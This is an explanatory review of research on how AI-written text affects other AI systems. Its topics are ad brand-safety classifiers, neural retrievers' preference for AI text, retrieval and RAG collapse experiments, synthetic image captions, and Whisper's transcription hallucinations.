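*Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) explains how these tools work. A provider collects a page's text and metadata, such as its title. AI models and fixed rules then assign risk levels in categories such as crime or alcohol, and the provider stores the result. When someone opens the page, its advertising space is auctioned while it loads. The software that bids for each advertiser receives the provider's labels and doesn't bid if the page breaks that advertiser's rules.

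One of the articles Smith and colleagues examined was about an update to Samsung Galaxy phones. Integral Ad Science (IAS), a large provider, rated the article high risk for drug content, but the researchers could find no reason for the rating.

For example, a maker of phone cases might be willing to pay $6 per thousand views for an ad on that page, and a bank $4. The phone-case company has a rule against drug content, so its software doesn't bid, and the bank, which has no such rule, wins. If the winner pays its bid, the publisher gets a third less than the phone-case company would have paid, and that company misses readers who are probably interested in phones.

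Some bidding software uses a label as one factor in a prediction rather than as a strict rule. It might estimate the chance that a viewer will buy something and multiply this by the profit from a sale. If pages labelled "drugs" have led to half as many purchases, the software might cut the $6 bid to $3, and the bank would still win.

A wrong tag in a recommender can attract clicks that seem to confirm it. If a wrong label on a web page blocks an advert from appearing there, the advertiser gets no clicks or other results that could reveal the mistake. The mistake can also recur each time the page loads, because a provider may reuse its stored rating instead of classifying the page again.

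The opposite error puts an advert where the advertiser doesn't want it. If a brand-safety tool used only the cheerful caption on the syringe photo, it could label the image as environmental content, and an advert for children's garden toys might appear beside it. Smith and colleagues found a similar real case in which DoubleVerify, another provider, didn't flag an article for death and injury even though the article reported 9 dead and 2,750 injured when Hezbollah's pagers exploded.

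### How often brand-safety tools disagree

Smith and colleagues also provide the best measurements. They collected ratings by IAS, DoubleVerify and Oracle for 3,219 news articles on 51 websites. Of these articles, 44% were rated unsafe by at least one provider. The researchers could compare ratings for the 672 articles that two or three providers had rated.

| Providers compared | Articles | Disagreed on whether the article was safe | Agreement beyond chance (alpha) |
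|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle and DoubleVerify | 249 | 14% | 0.53 |
| IAS and Oracle | 329 | 30% | 0.42 |
| IAS and DoubleVerify | 94 | 37% | 0.19 |
| All three | 89 | 42% | 0.35 |

The last column shows Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It is useful here because two tools that each call most articles safe will often agree by chance. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8, and 0.67 is the minimum for tentative conclusions. None of these comparisons reaches 0.67.

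Disagreement about overall safety doesn't prove that either tool made a mistake, because IAS has 29 categories and Oracle has 10. IAS can flag an article about a protest, for example, when Oracle has no category for it. Smith and colleagues also compared matching categories. In the 369 comparisons where at least one provider flagged the article, the providers disagreed in 231 (63%). For hate speech, they disagreed in 27 of 31.

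If two providers define a category the same way, at least one is wrong whenever they disagree, so these figures indicate many errors among flagged articles. But one company's "crime" category could cover murder reports while another's also covers courtroom dramas. Differing definitions between companies can't explain every inconsistency, however, since IAS itself rated one article unsafe for "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" and safe for "Drugs". The 63% also excludes the many articles that neither provider flagged, so it isn't an error rate for all articles.

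The sample is also limited, because the researchers could see ratings only on sites that load them in the reader's browser, and all 89 articles with three ratings came from Forbes. The pager explosions were in September 2024, so at least some of the ratings are probably about two years old. Newer models may do better. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) tested versions of Gemini, GPT and Llama on videos that professional reviewers had labelled for brand safety, but it measured the models' labels, not what happens to adverts afterwards.

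The cost of wrong labels is even less certain. Smith and colleagues cite an industry report's estimate that US news publishers missed out on $2.8 billion in 2019 because of mistaken or overcautious blocking. That estimate is weak evidence about errors by current AI models, because it concerns lists of forbidden words, which could block an article on breast cancer for containing "breast".

These studies also don't show that AI-written titles or captions caused any of the wrong labels. The providers keep their models secret, and Smith and colleagues didn't record who or what wrote each title. A publisher could test this by putting the same article on two pages, one with an accurate title and one with a false machine-written title, and comparing the ratings and bids.

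## Experiments on search and recommendation systems fed with AI-written text

People outside Google and Instagram can't see which pages or posts a ranking system left out. So researchers build their own small search engines or recommenders, add AI-written text and record the results.

A search or recommendation system fed with AI-written text can go wrong in three ways. It can rank AI text above equally relevant human text, its answers can become less varied, and its answers can become false. These problems can occur separately. For example, an AI summary ranked first may be accurate, and ten identical answers may all be correct. None of the experiments below measured all three problems.

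### How a neural ranker scores a document

Older search software matches words. BM25, a formula still widely used, scores a document higher when it contains the query's words and gives rare words more weight.

Neural rankers are designed to match queries and documents by meaning. They turn the query and each document into embeddings, then score the match by multiplying and adding their numbers, as in the rabbit video example. Many systems then pass the hundred or so highest-scoring documents to a slower, more precise model called a re-ranker.

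Developers often train neural rankers on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search questions with passages that people marked as relevant. Training raises the scores of marked passages relative to other passages. The ranker can learn from any difference between marked and other passages, including a difference in style. If it learns to rank AI-written text above equally relevant human text, it has source bias.

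An early explanation for this bias was that AI text is more predictable. A language model can assign a probability *p* to each word in a passage, and perplexity summarises those probabilities:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Chatbots write by choosing likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. Many neural rankers were developed from BERT, an older language model. These rankers might represent predictable text more cleanly, which would make that text easier to match with a query.

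### The first experiments on source bias

For *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023), Dai, Zhou and colleagues had Meta's model Llama 2 rewrite every document in two existing test collections to create pairs of documents with the same meaning. SciFact has 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 queries, and NQ320K has 109,739 Wikipedia passages and 7,830 questions. The team then searched the originals and rewrites together.

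Each score below is close to the percentage of queries for which that version of a correct document ranked first. The relative difference is the human score minus the AI score, divided by the average of the two, so a negative number means the ranker favoured AI text.

| Ranker | SciFact, human version | SciFact, AI version | Relative difference, SciFact | Relative difference, NQ320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
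| BM25 | 26.7 | 21.0 | +23.9% | +16.5% |
| ANCE (neural) | 15.3 | 24.7 | −47.0% | −26.9% |
| TAS-B (neural) | 20.0 | 31.7 | −45.3% | −7.1% |
| Contriever (neural) | 24.0 | 31.0 | −25.5% | −22.6% |

The bias was even stronger for a re-ranker called monoT5 on SciFact, at −67.3%. The researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs of originals and rewrites from each collection without knowing which was which, and judged the two equally relevant in at least 98% of cases.

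The gap narrows when lower-ranked results are included. On SciFact, ANCE's preference falls from 47% for the first result to 14% over the top five. A RAG system that fetches several passages would therefore often receive both versions. The experiment can't show whether answers get worse, because the rewrites were meant to keep the originals' claims.

BM25 ranked human text higher here, possibly because humans wrote the queries. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also had GPT-4 rephrase the queries. BM25 and three similar formulas then tended to rank AI documents higher, because the queries' wording was closer to that of the AI documents. This matters for AI search, where a model often writes the query.

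### Training explains more than predictability does

Dai and colleagues had tested Contriever only after its training on MS MARCO. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the original results and then tested an earlier version of the model, trained on raw text without relevance labels. This version favoured human text by 19.9% on SciFact and 17.7% on NQ320K, which showed that training on MS MARCO had shifted the model's preference to AI-written text.

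Training on MS MARCO didn't always push rankers towards AI text. Xion and Nejdl compared four rankers before and after this training, and one went from a strong preference for AI text to a slight preference for human text on NQ320K. Another, E5, had an extreme preference for AI text on SciFact that became milder after training.

The training text could shift the preference either way. When the researchers trained the early version of Contriever on human passages from NQ320K, it favoured human text by 96.4%. Training it on AI rewrites of those passages made it favour AI text by 49.7%. A developer who trains a ranker on recent web pages could therefore strengthen source bias unintentionally.

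The evidence that rankers favor predictable text has become weaker. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argued that rankers overrate low-perplexity (more predictable) documents. Xion and Nejdl tested pairs of human and AI passages to see whether the ranker gave the higher score to the passage that was more predictable to it. On SciFact, it did so for 42.2% of pairs with the early Contriever and 46.1% after training on MS MARCO, both below the 50% expected by chance.

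Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, compared perplexity with scores across about 57.6 million query-document pairs. The strongest correlation was −0.033, so perplexity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Whether a document is on topic probably explains most of the variation, so a weak overall correlation could hide a small effect of perplexity on how two versions of the same text score. But Xion and Nejdl compared such versions directly and found no sign of this effect.

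Huang and colleagues have a better explanation for why rankers favour AI text. Passages that people marked as relevant in MS MARCO are more predictable than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer words, and AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A ranker that learns to recognise the style of a "relevant" passage will therefore favour AI text too. These two traits are only examples, and the ranker may be using others that are harder to name.

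The team tested 13 rankers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on every dataset, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. Results were mixed for general-purpose embedding models, which developers also use for RAG. BCE favoured human text on 12 of the datasets, while GTE favoured AI text on 13. So we can't know a commercial search engine's bias without testing it.

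Huang and colleagues also found a way to reduce the bias without retraining. They measured how AI rewriting shifts a document's embedding on average, then removed the part of each embedding that lies in that direction:

new embedding = old embedding − (old embedding · *n*) × *n*

Here *n* is the average shift, scaled to length 1, and the dot is the multiply-and-add operation used to compute scores. On five datasets, this correction left 10% of the original bias in ANCE and 67% in another ranker, DRAGON. Changing the passages used as wrong answers in training also reduced the bias, but made search results somewhat worse.

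### Retrieval collapse

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) added a language model that wrote answers from the search results, so they could measure the accuracy of those answers as well as ranking. All three work at NAVER, which runs South Korea's best-known search engine.

Researchers took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each through Google. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, write 20 articles per question by combining some of those pages. They told it to act as an SEO specialist and include distinctive keywords from the originals. They added one article per question at a time until two-thirds of the pool was AI-written, and ranked the pool with BM25 and, separately, with a language model.

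| AI share of pool | AI share of top ten, BM25 | Correct answers, BM25 | AI share of top ten, language model | Correct answers, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 69.5% | 45% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 69.1% | 76% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 67.7% | 80% | 70.2% |

By the end, AI articles filled about eight of the top ten places. Random selection from the same pool would have given them between six and seven, so most of their share came from the number of articles added, and the rest came from the rankers scoring them higher. The higher scores can't be attributed to source bias alone, because the AI articles contained keywords chosen to raise their ranking.

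Accuracy barely changed when AI-written articles replaced original pages as evidence, partly because the articles contained the correct answer more often. An AI judge found it in 66.8% of them, against 51.7% of the original pages, presumably because each article combined several pages. Yu and colleagues call the result a collapse in the diversity of sources, but they counted only how many sources were AI-written. They didn't measure whether the articles contained fewer facts or viewpoints, or whether the answers became more alike.

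A repeat of the experiment used deliberately false articles, in which a model had replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. These did much worse. When false articles made up two-thirds of the pool, BM25 gave them 19% of the top ten places and the language model gave them less than 0.1%. The model that wrote the answers almost never cited them.

With BM25, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. The team attributes this drop to the false articles, but it could easily be noise. When the language model did the ranking, accuracy dropped by 1.8 points at one stage even though almost no false articles had reached the top ten.

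The false articles aren't a good stand-in for ordinary hallucinations. GPT-5-nano wrote them as clickbait and didn't use the original pages, which may have made them easier to reject. A hallucination in an otherwise careful summary of good pages would be harder to catch, and neither version of the experiment tested that case separately.

### RAG collapse

In *RAG Collapse* (August 2026), Druck and Smith measured the variety of answers to find out what happens when a model's answer becomes a web page that the same model later retrieves. This loop involves no retraining, unlike the model collapse that can occur when models learn from model output.

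In the most realistic version of their experiment, called Search, the researchers started with a pool of pages that ChatGPT had cited for a question. GPT-5.2 answered the question ten times, using pages that a search tool selected from the pool. The researchers had the model expand one answer into an article, added the article to the pool and repeated the process for up to 30 rounds. In a simpler version, they replaced one original page with a new article each round, so the model always received its own writing.

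For questions about the best products, places or people, a set of ten answers counted as collapsed if all ten named exactly the same ones. For broader questions, such as how to improve your personal branding, a set counted as collapsed if GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases of each other.

Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. In the largest group, which ran 742 questions through the Search version, the share of collapsed questions rose from 7% to 74%. When the team added no articles, the answers kept their normal variety. Answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed in the simpler version.

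When the question was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", xQc appeared in half of the answers at first and in all of them after five rounds. Ninja, whom many earlier answers had named, had disappeared by then. Nine separate runs of the same question ended with different sets of streamers, so the answers were not gradually converging on the best list.

A single article could have a large effect. In the simpler version, 23% of the product, place and people questions had collapsed after the model received one of its own articles, compared with 29% when the team replaced every page at once. The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time they were available, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written pages. AI authorship by itself therefore made little difference, unlike in the experiments on source bias.

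Part of the advantage came from quality, since the new articles answered the question more directly. When Druck and Smith compared only pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited its own articles 38.2% of the time and the original pages 13.3%. They can't tell whether the remaining gap came from the articles' style or from their agreement with the model's own answer. Testing an article with the model's style but a different answer would help to separate the two.

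Labels might change this behaviour. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, researchers told three models whether a person or an AI had written each source, and found that models can favour sources labelled as human-written. The articles in Druck and Smith's simulations had no such label.

The simulations don't show that answers become false. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because these have one correct answer, so users should want the answers to agree. An invented detail in an early answer could survive as xQc did, but they did not test this.

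Druck and Smith work for Graphite, which advises companies on how to appear in AI search results. A finding that one well-matched page can change an AI's answer is good for that business, though the firm has published its raw data. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) described the same research in June, under the name "AI search collapse". It quotes a sentence that also appears in the August paper and uses the Twitch question as an example, so the article and the paper count as one piece of evidence.

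### Recommenders retrained on clicks

A recommender can also build up bias because it learns from clicks on items it chose to show. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Source Echo Chamber*, simulated this with AI-written items on three datasets. They compared periods when human items dominate, when both kinds coexist and when AI items dominate. Source bias appeared in the recommendations and grew as AI items entered users' histories and then the training data. The team measured which items the system recommended, not whether they were accurate.

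A short calculation shows how the bias can grow even if users like both kinds of item equally. Suppose half of all items are AI-written, and the ranker's source bias makes it show 1.2 AI items for every human one. AI items then fill 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 55%, of the recommendations. Users click on both kinds at the same rate, so AI items also get 55% of the clicks. After retraining, the recommender treats those clicks as a sign of popularity and applies its bias again:

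new ratio of AI to human items = 1.2 × ratio among the last round's clicks

After ten rounds the ratio is 1.2 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 6.2 to 1.

This assumes that every click comes from a recommendation. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) uses a more realistic design, in which simulated users follow a recommendation with a set probability and otherwise choose for themselves. If half of the clicks are users' own choices, split evenly between AI and human items, the bias soon stops growing.

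| Round | AI share of recommendations if all clicks come from them | AI share if half of clicks do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 59% | 57% |
| 5 | 71% | 59% |
| 10 | 86% | 59% |

The effect on accuracy depends on how often AI and human items have false captions. If the rate is 5% for both, the loop leaves the overall share of false captions at 5%. If the rate is 10% for AI items and 5% for human items, the share rises from 7.5% in an evenly mixed feed to about 9.3% after ten rounds in the worse case.

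Findings about variety also depend on whether it is measured for each person or across all users. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) modelled an online shop whose recommender regularly retrains on purchases. Individual customers bought a wider range of products, while purchases across all customers became more concentrated on a few. The products weren't AI-written, but the same could happen with articles or videos, and a study that measured only individual feeds would miss the overall concentration.

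Researchers also have to decide how their simulated users behave. *EchoTrace* (2026) keeps some real behaviour in the simulation by mixing a fraction of the recommended items with things that people chose in the same period. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), language models with personas and memories simulate the users. That is riskier for a study of AI-written items, because a model might prefer AI text when a person wouldn't.

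### How closely the simulations resemble a real search engine

The simulated pools contain a larger share of AI text than the web does. AI wrote half of the documents in Dai and colleagues' pool and two-thirds of those in Yu and colleagues' last round. Visokay and colleagues put the share on the public web at about 24% in August 2026, and about 12% in the most-linked tier. Forecasts have often been much higher. Europol estimated in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

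The share can be higher for commercial questions. When Druck and Smith ran a detector on the pages ChatGPT had cited for their questions, it flagged 38.9% as AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT's search favours AI text, because nobody knows how many of the pages it could have chosen were AI-written. A large share of AI text also doesn't necessarily make answers identical. In the simpler version of the simulation, about 40% of the original January pages for the product, place and people questions were AI-written, but only about 3% of those questions started out collapsed.

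These experiments also left out the defences of real search engines, which can weigh a site's links and reputation, remove near-duplicates and penalise spam. Google, for example, has a policy against "scaled content abuse", which covers pages mass-produced to manipulate rankings. Yu and colleagues' 20 articles per question all came from the same ten pages, so a near-duplicate filter might have removed many of them. Druck and Smith's simpler version skipped the search and gave the model its own articles directly. Neither study added new human-written pages as the AI articles accumulated.

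These defences are weakest when there are few other pages to rank, as with the joke article about hot-dog-eating journalists. For a question that almost nobody has written about, a test pool of ten pages may be nearly as large as the real one.

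## Machine-written captions and transcripts used to train other models

Makers of image and speech models deliberately add AI-written text to their training data, whereas in the experiments on search and recommendation, such text enters systems without their designers intending it. The model makers know that some of the text is false, but the human text it replaces can be worse.

### Why developers replace human captions

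Image generators learn from pictures paired with text, much of it alt text from web pages. This alt text often doesn't describe the picture. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's report on its image generator DALL-E 3, includes a photo of a bathtub whose alt text advertises a plumbing website, and one of a quilt on an ironing board whose alt text is "is he finished...just about!"

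Even when people write accurate captions, they leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, such as the sink in a kitchen or the colour and number of the chairs, so an image generator gets little practice with those words. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2024) includes a photo captioned "Moyie BC railway". The paper's model replaced that caption with a description of a yellow train running beside water among autumn trees. The new caption is much more useful for teaching a generator to draw trains, but it omits the place name.

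A captioning model is a language model that also receives a numerical summary of the picture. In simplified form, training adjusts it to raise this total for the captions in its training set:

caption score = sum over all words of log P(word, given the earlier words and the picture)

The earlier words in a caption can influence the model's next word more than the picture does. After "a botanical drawing of", a plant name is likely to come next, whatever the drawing shows. The model can therefore confidently name a species with very little evidence from the image.

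### What OpenAI measured for DALL-E 3

Betker's team trained three generators on the same images. One had only human captions, and the others had 95% machine captions, either short or long. The team then made 50,000 images with each and measured how well they matched a caption, using CLIP, a model that turns both pictures and text into embeddings:

CLIP score = 100 × (image embedding · caption embedding) ÷ (product of their lengths)

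Both generators trained on machine captions scored higher than the one trained on human captions. The gain was under two points when the test used human captions and larger when it used long machine captions. Scores also rose with the share of machine captions, up to 95%, the highest share tested. OpenAI therefore trained DALL-E 3 on 95% machine captions and 5% human ones. The human captions kept the generator from becoming dependent on patterns in the machine captions, such as starting every sentence with "a".

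DALL-E 3 got 70.4% of a set of difficult short prompts right, compared with 49.0% for DALL-E 2, when scored by a GPT-4-based model. Captions can't account for all of the improvement, because OpenAI changed many other things between the two versions.

Betker and colleagues describe a downside of synthetic captions in their section on limitations, although they had concluded from the CLIP scores that there was none. Given a botanical drawing, the captioner often made up a genus and species, even when the correct name was printed on the page. With birds, it invented the species or didn't mention it. As a result, they write, DALL-E 3 is "unreliable at generating imagery for specific terms", and they show a failed attempt at *Arum dioscoridis*, a flowering plant. The captioner was also poor at stating where objects were, and DALL-E 3 had trouble placing them.

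The team didn't test this explanation by correcting the names and training again. The explanation is still reasonable and doesn't really conflict with the CLIP results, because an average over 50,000 mostly ordinary scenes would hardly change if the generator got every rare plant wrong.

### One wrong species name

Suppose a captioner labels a drawing of *Arum dioscoridis* as *Arum maculatum*, a more common relative. An image generator trained on that caption learns to associate the drawing with the wrong name, and has one fewer example of the right name. The error does little harm to the common plant's name if the corpus has thousands of correctly labeled pictures of that plant. But if only 20 pictures show the rarer plant and 15 are mislabeled, the generator has five correct examples to learn from, and someone who types the correct name may get a generic flower.

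When a model captions a drawing of a rare plant as a common one, the effect on picture search depends on how the search works. If it matches queries against stored captions, only that drawing is misfiled, and correcting the caption fixes it. But many systems search with a CLIP-style model, which learns to give a picture and its own caption similar embeddings and to separate that picture from other captions. If enough captions in its training data contain this error, a search for the common plant could also return pictures of the rare one that no machine captioned. Correcting the captions wouldn't help until someone retrained the model.

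In *BioCAP*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured how careless captions affect this kind of search. They trained CLIP-style models on pictures of plants, animals and fungi labelled with their species names, then added captions written under different instructions. When asked only for a short description, the captioner described a common elbow orchid as "a tiny bug-like shape" on a stick. It described small, insect-like flowers on an arching stem once it was told to focus on visible traits and given example captions and facts about the species from Wikipedia.

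| Captions added to the species names | Species identified correctly | Text searches with the right picture in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 31.2% |
| Plain instruction | 27.0% | 28.2% |
| Instruction to focus on traits | 30.8% | 45.2% |
| Traits, model captions and Wikipedia | 33.8% | 54.3% |

The model did worse with the plain captions than with no captions, even though every picture still had its species name. Invented details probably explain only part of this, because the captions were also vague. One described a white-eared honeyeater as a small bird with green feathers and a white patch, which fits many birds. The best instructions are also of limited use because they require someone to know the species already, so they would not help with an unlabelled drawing from the web.

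### When a caption set with errors is still better

*RICO* (2025) credits DALL-E 3 with popularising recaptioning, which developers now use for image generators, language models that accept pictures and CLIP-style models. A Google paper from the same month as DALL-E 3's release, *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023), also found that synthetic captions improved image generation on all measures. Some developers have since dropped human captions altogether. For the generator described in *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote at least one paragraph about every training image, and the choice of captioning model substantially affected the finished generator.

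Human web text is a less accurate baseline than one might expect. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to look for the objects named in captions for 1,000 images. GPT-4o couldn't find 18.8% of the objects named in the original text, compared with 17.0% and 19.7% for two captioning models. The machine captions named about three times as many objects, so a typical one had about five correct objects and one invented one, while the original text had fewer than two correct objects.

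The extra correct detail seems to have been worth the extra errors. When the team fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on each set of captions, it produced correct images for 41.5% and 38.8% of test prompts with the two machine-written sets, and 36.5% with the original text. Reducing the weight of suspicious words added 1.5 percentage points for both machine-written sets. The method treats a word as suspicious if a model would have predicted it without seeing the picture, which is how a made-up species name would arise.

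The best evidence on both the benefit and the harm comes from Tencent. In *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) began by measuring errors in existing caption sets. They used GPT-4o to split each caption into visual details and judge each one. In a sample of 1,000 captions from Li and colleagues' Recap-DataComp-1B, about a quarter of the details were invented, and only 29.7% of the captions had no invented details.

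The Tencent team then trained models that read images on 20 million image-text pairs from each of four sets. One set had alt text, one had captions from an ordinary captioning model, Qwen2-VL, and one had captions from a version of Qwen2-VL that the team had trained to invent less. These three sets appear to share the same images. The fourth, Recap-DataComp, had different images.

| Training text | Average score, 15 tasks | Animals | Plants | New captions without inventions |
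|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text | 53.1 | 60.6 | 37.8 | 68.4% |
| Ordinary machine captions | 58.3 | 54.3 | 32.2 | 65.1% |
| Low-error machine captions | 59.4 | 61.8 | 44.1 | 73.9% |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 52.1 | 54.6 | 28.6 | 33.8% |

In a separate test, Qwen2-VL, which wrote the ordinary machine captions, produced captions without inventions for only 48.3% of images. Training on its captions still gave a better model overall than training on alt text. But that model was worse at recognising animals and plants, a weakness OpenAI had also reported. Each category had only about 60 pictures, so the individual scores are rough. The captions may also have left species out rather than misnamed them. The low-error captioner could avoid both problems more easily because it received the original alt text and had learned to keep any names that fitted the picture.

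Models do seem to inherit errors from their captions, but the effect is a few percentage points, much smaller than the gap in the last column between Recap-DataComp (33.8%) and alt text (68.4%). After the team gave all the models the same light extra training, the alt-text model fell to 39.3%, below the Recap-DataComp model at 43.6%. The two sets of Qwen2-VL captions make a fairer comparison, and there the gap remained after the extra training (66.2% against 71.9%).

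Lai, Saveris and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models* that it remains unsettled whether machine captions can completely replace alt text. Alt text is often the only source for the names of places and species.

### Why Whisper writes sentences over silence

Speech recognition has the same weakness as captioning. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, predicts each word of a transcript from the earlier words and a numerical summary of the sound. When the recording contains no speech, the sound provides little information for predicting words, so Whisper tends to write whatever commonly appears in transcripts.

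Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio with matching transcripts from the internet, as Radford, Kim and colleagues describe in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. Online subtitles often thank viewers or ask them to subscribe, sometimes while only music is playing, which would explain why Whisper writes "Thank you for watching!" over silence. OpenAI hasn't published the corpus, so outsiders can't search it for the subtitles responsible. But the team documented a very similar effect in early versions of Whisper, which guessed the speaker's name, almost always wrongly, because many transcripts included one. They stopped this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without names.

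OpenAI trained Whisper on some audio without speech, labelled with a special marker meaning "no speech", but the software that runs Whisper has to act on that marker. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, notes that vLLM, a program companies use to run models, has no setting for it.

Radford's team also tried to remove transcripts that other speech recognisers had made. Earlier research had found that training translation systems on a mix of human and machine text could seriously harm them, and the team didn't want Whisper to learn what it called "transcript-ese". It looked for signs of older software, such as text all in capitals or without commas. When the team later inspected sources with high error rates, it found machine-made captions that the filters had missed.

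OpenAI removed machine transcripts from Whisper's training data because older speech recognisers wrote cruder transcripts than people did. A year later, it used 95% machine captions to train DALL-E 3, since its captioner described pictures better than alt text did. The transcript filters would work less well today. Whisper writes capitals and commas, so a developer who collects subtitles now can't exclude its transcripts by checking for missing capitals and commas.

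### The recordings in Careless Whisper

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper on 13,140 short clips from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran every clip twice, in April and May 2023, because invented passages usually changed between runs while the real words stayed the same. After checking the suspicious clips by hand, they found invented text in 187, or 1.4% of all clips.

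One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper continued with a recipe, which was different each time. The team classed 38% of the inventions, about 71 clips, as harmful:

- Some added violence or sexual content. A speaker said a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he killed a number of people.
- Others made up names, family relationships or illnesses, which could be serious in a medical record.
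- A third group gave the text false authority, for example by thanking viewers or directing them to the website of FEMA, the US disaster agency.

Clips from people with aphasia had a higher rate. The researchers link this to longer pauses, which give Whisper more silence to fill.

The 1.4% figure is probably too low for these clips, because the first check would have missed any phrase that Whisper invented identically in both runs, and Whisper repeats some invented phrases very consistently. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collected the most common ones into a "Bag of Hallucinations" that software can use to find and delete them.

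Later studies report much higher rates, mainly because they use recordings without speech. Their figures below are all for large-v3, a widely used version of Whisper.

| Study | Audio | Clips with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Interviews | 1.4% |
| *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* | No speech | 40.3% |
| Aparin and colleagues | No speech | 86.9% |
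| Zolkepli | Room noise (42 clips) | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | Music (600 clips) | 97.0% |
| Zolkepli | Other sounds without voices (1,168 clips) | 89.9% |

The 40.3% comes from a summary in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), and the 86.9% from Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. Studies also count differently. Zolkepli's figures cover only output containing words. If a lone full stop counts too, the rate is 100% for all three kinds of audio. Zolkepli also switched off a step in which Whisper's software retries doubtful passages. Many products remove silence before Whisper receives the recording, so their users should get fewer hallucinations than the table suggests.

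Other speech recognition systems also hallucinate. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer systems on noise and found that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files, and FunASR for 29.3%. Koenecke and colleagues, quoted in The Freelance's *Don't Whisper it*, found no hallucinations in smaller tests of services that compete with Whisper.

### Speech models trained on Whisper's transcripts

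Developers often make a smaller or faster speech recogniser by running Whisper on unlabelled recordings and training a new model on its transcripts. According to Zolkepli, Distil-Whisper and the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper were trained this way. NVIDIA used a similar process to build Granary, a corpus in 25 languages, and then trained its Canary and Parakeet models on it.

These developers filter the transcripts first, and Granary's process has a step specifically for hallucinations. Zolkepli argues that this cleans the corpus but doesn't stop the new model from hallucinating, because deleting the clips where Whisper produced text over music leaves almost no examples in which the right answer is to write nothing. Many speech collections already exclude such clips. Zolkepli found obvious failures, such as words over silence or endless repetition, in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which draws on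 YouTube, compared with 0.41% in GigaSpeech, which uses podcasts and YouTube but cuts its clips to speech.

This is a good argument, but Zolkepli's benchmark didn't measure inheritance, because it included none of the models trained on filtered transcripts. There is also some evidence against the argument. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites a finding that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings. NVIDIA also added audio without speech to Canary's training data to reduce hallucinations.

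Training on silent clips can also make a model skip real speech. A Malay version of Whisper trained this way wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but when someone actually said one of Whisper's stock phrases, it transcribed the phrase 41.1% of the time, against 69.8% for the standard model. Zolkepli therefore trained on both silent clips and synthetic recordings of a voice saying "thank you for watching". The best resulting model wrote words for one of the 42 room-noise clips and transcribed 82.7% of the spoken phrases. On real-world recordings that contained no voices and had caused errors in an earlier model, it still wrote words 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9%.

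Other researchers have reduced hallucinations by adjusting Whisper's internal activity. Aparin and colleagues cut the hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* reports a cut of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy. These improvements don't correct the transcripts that older versions have already produced.

### Subtitles, video search and text corpora

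For *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), researchers trained a model for video search on machine-written captions of Facebook and Instagram videos. These captions are separate from Instagram's machine-written titles. The model was better at finding videos than one trained on users' own captions, but less accurate at classifying them. The researchers suspected that repetitive phrasing was the cause, found it in about 3% of the captions, and had a language model rewrite them.

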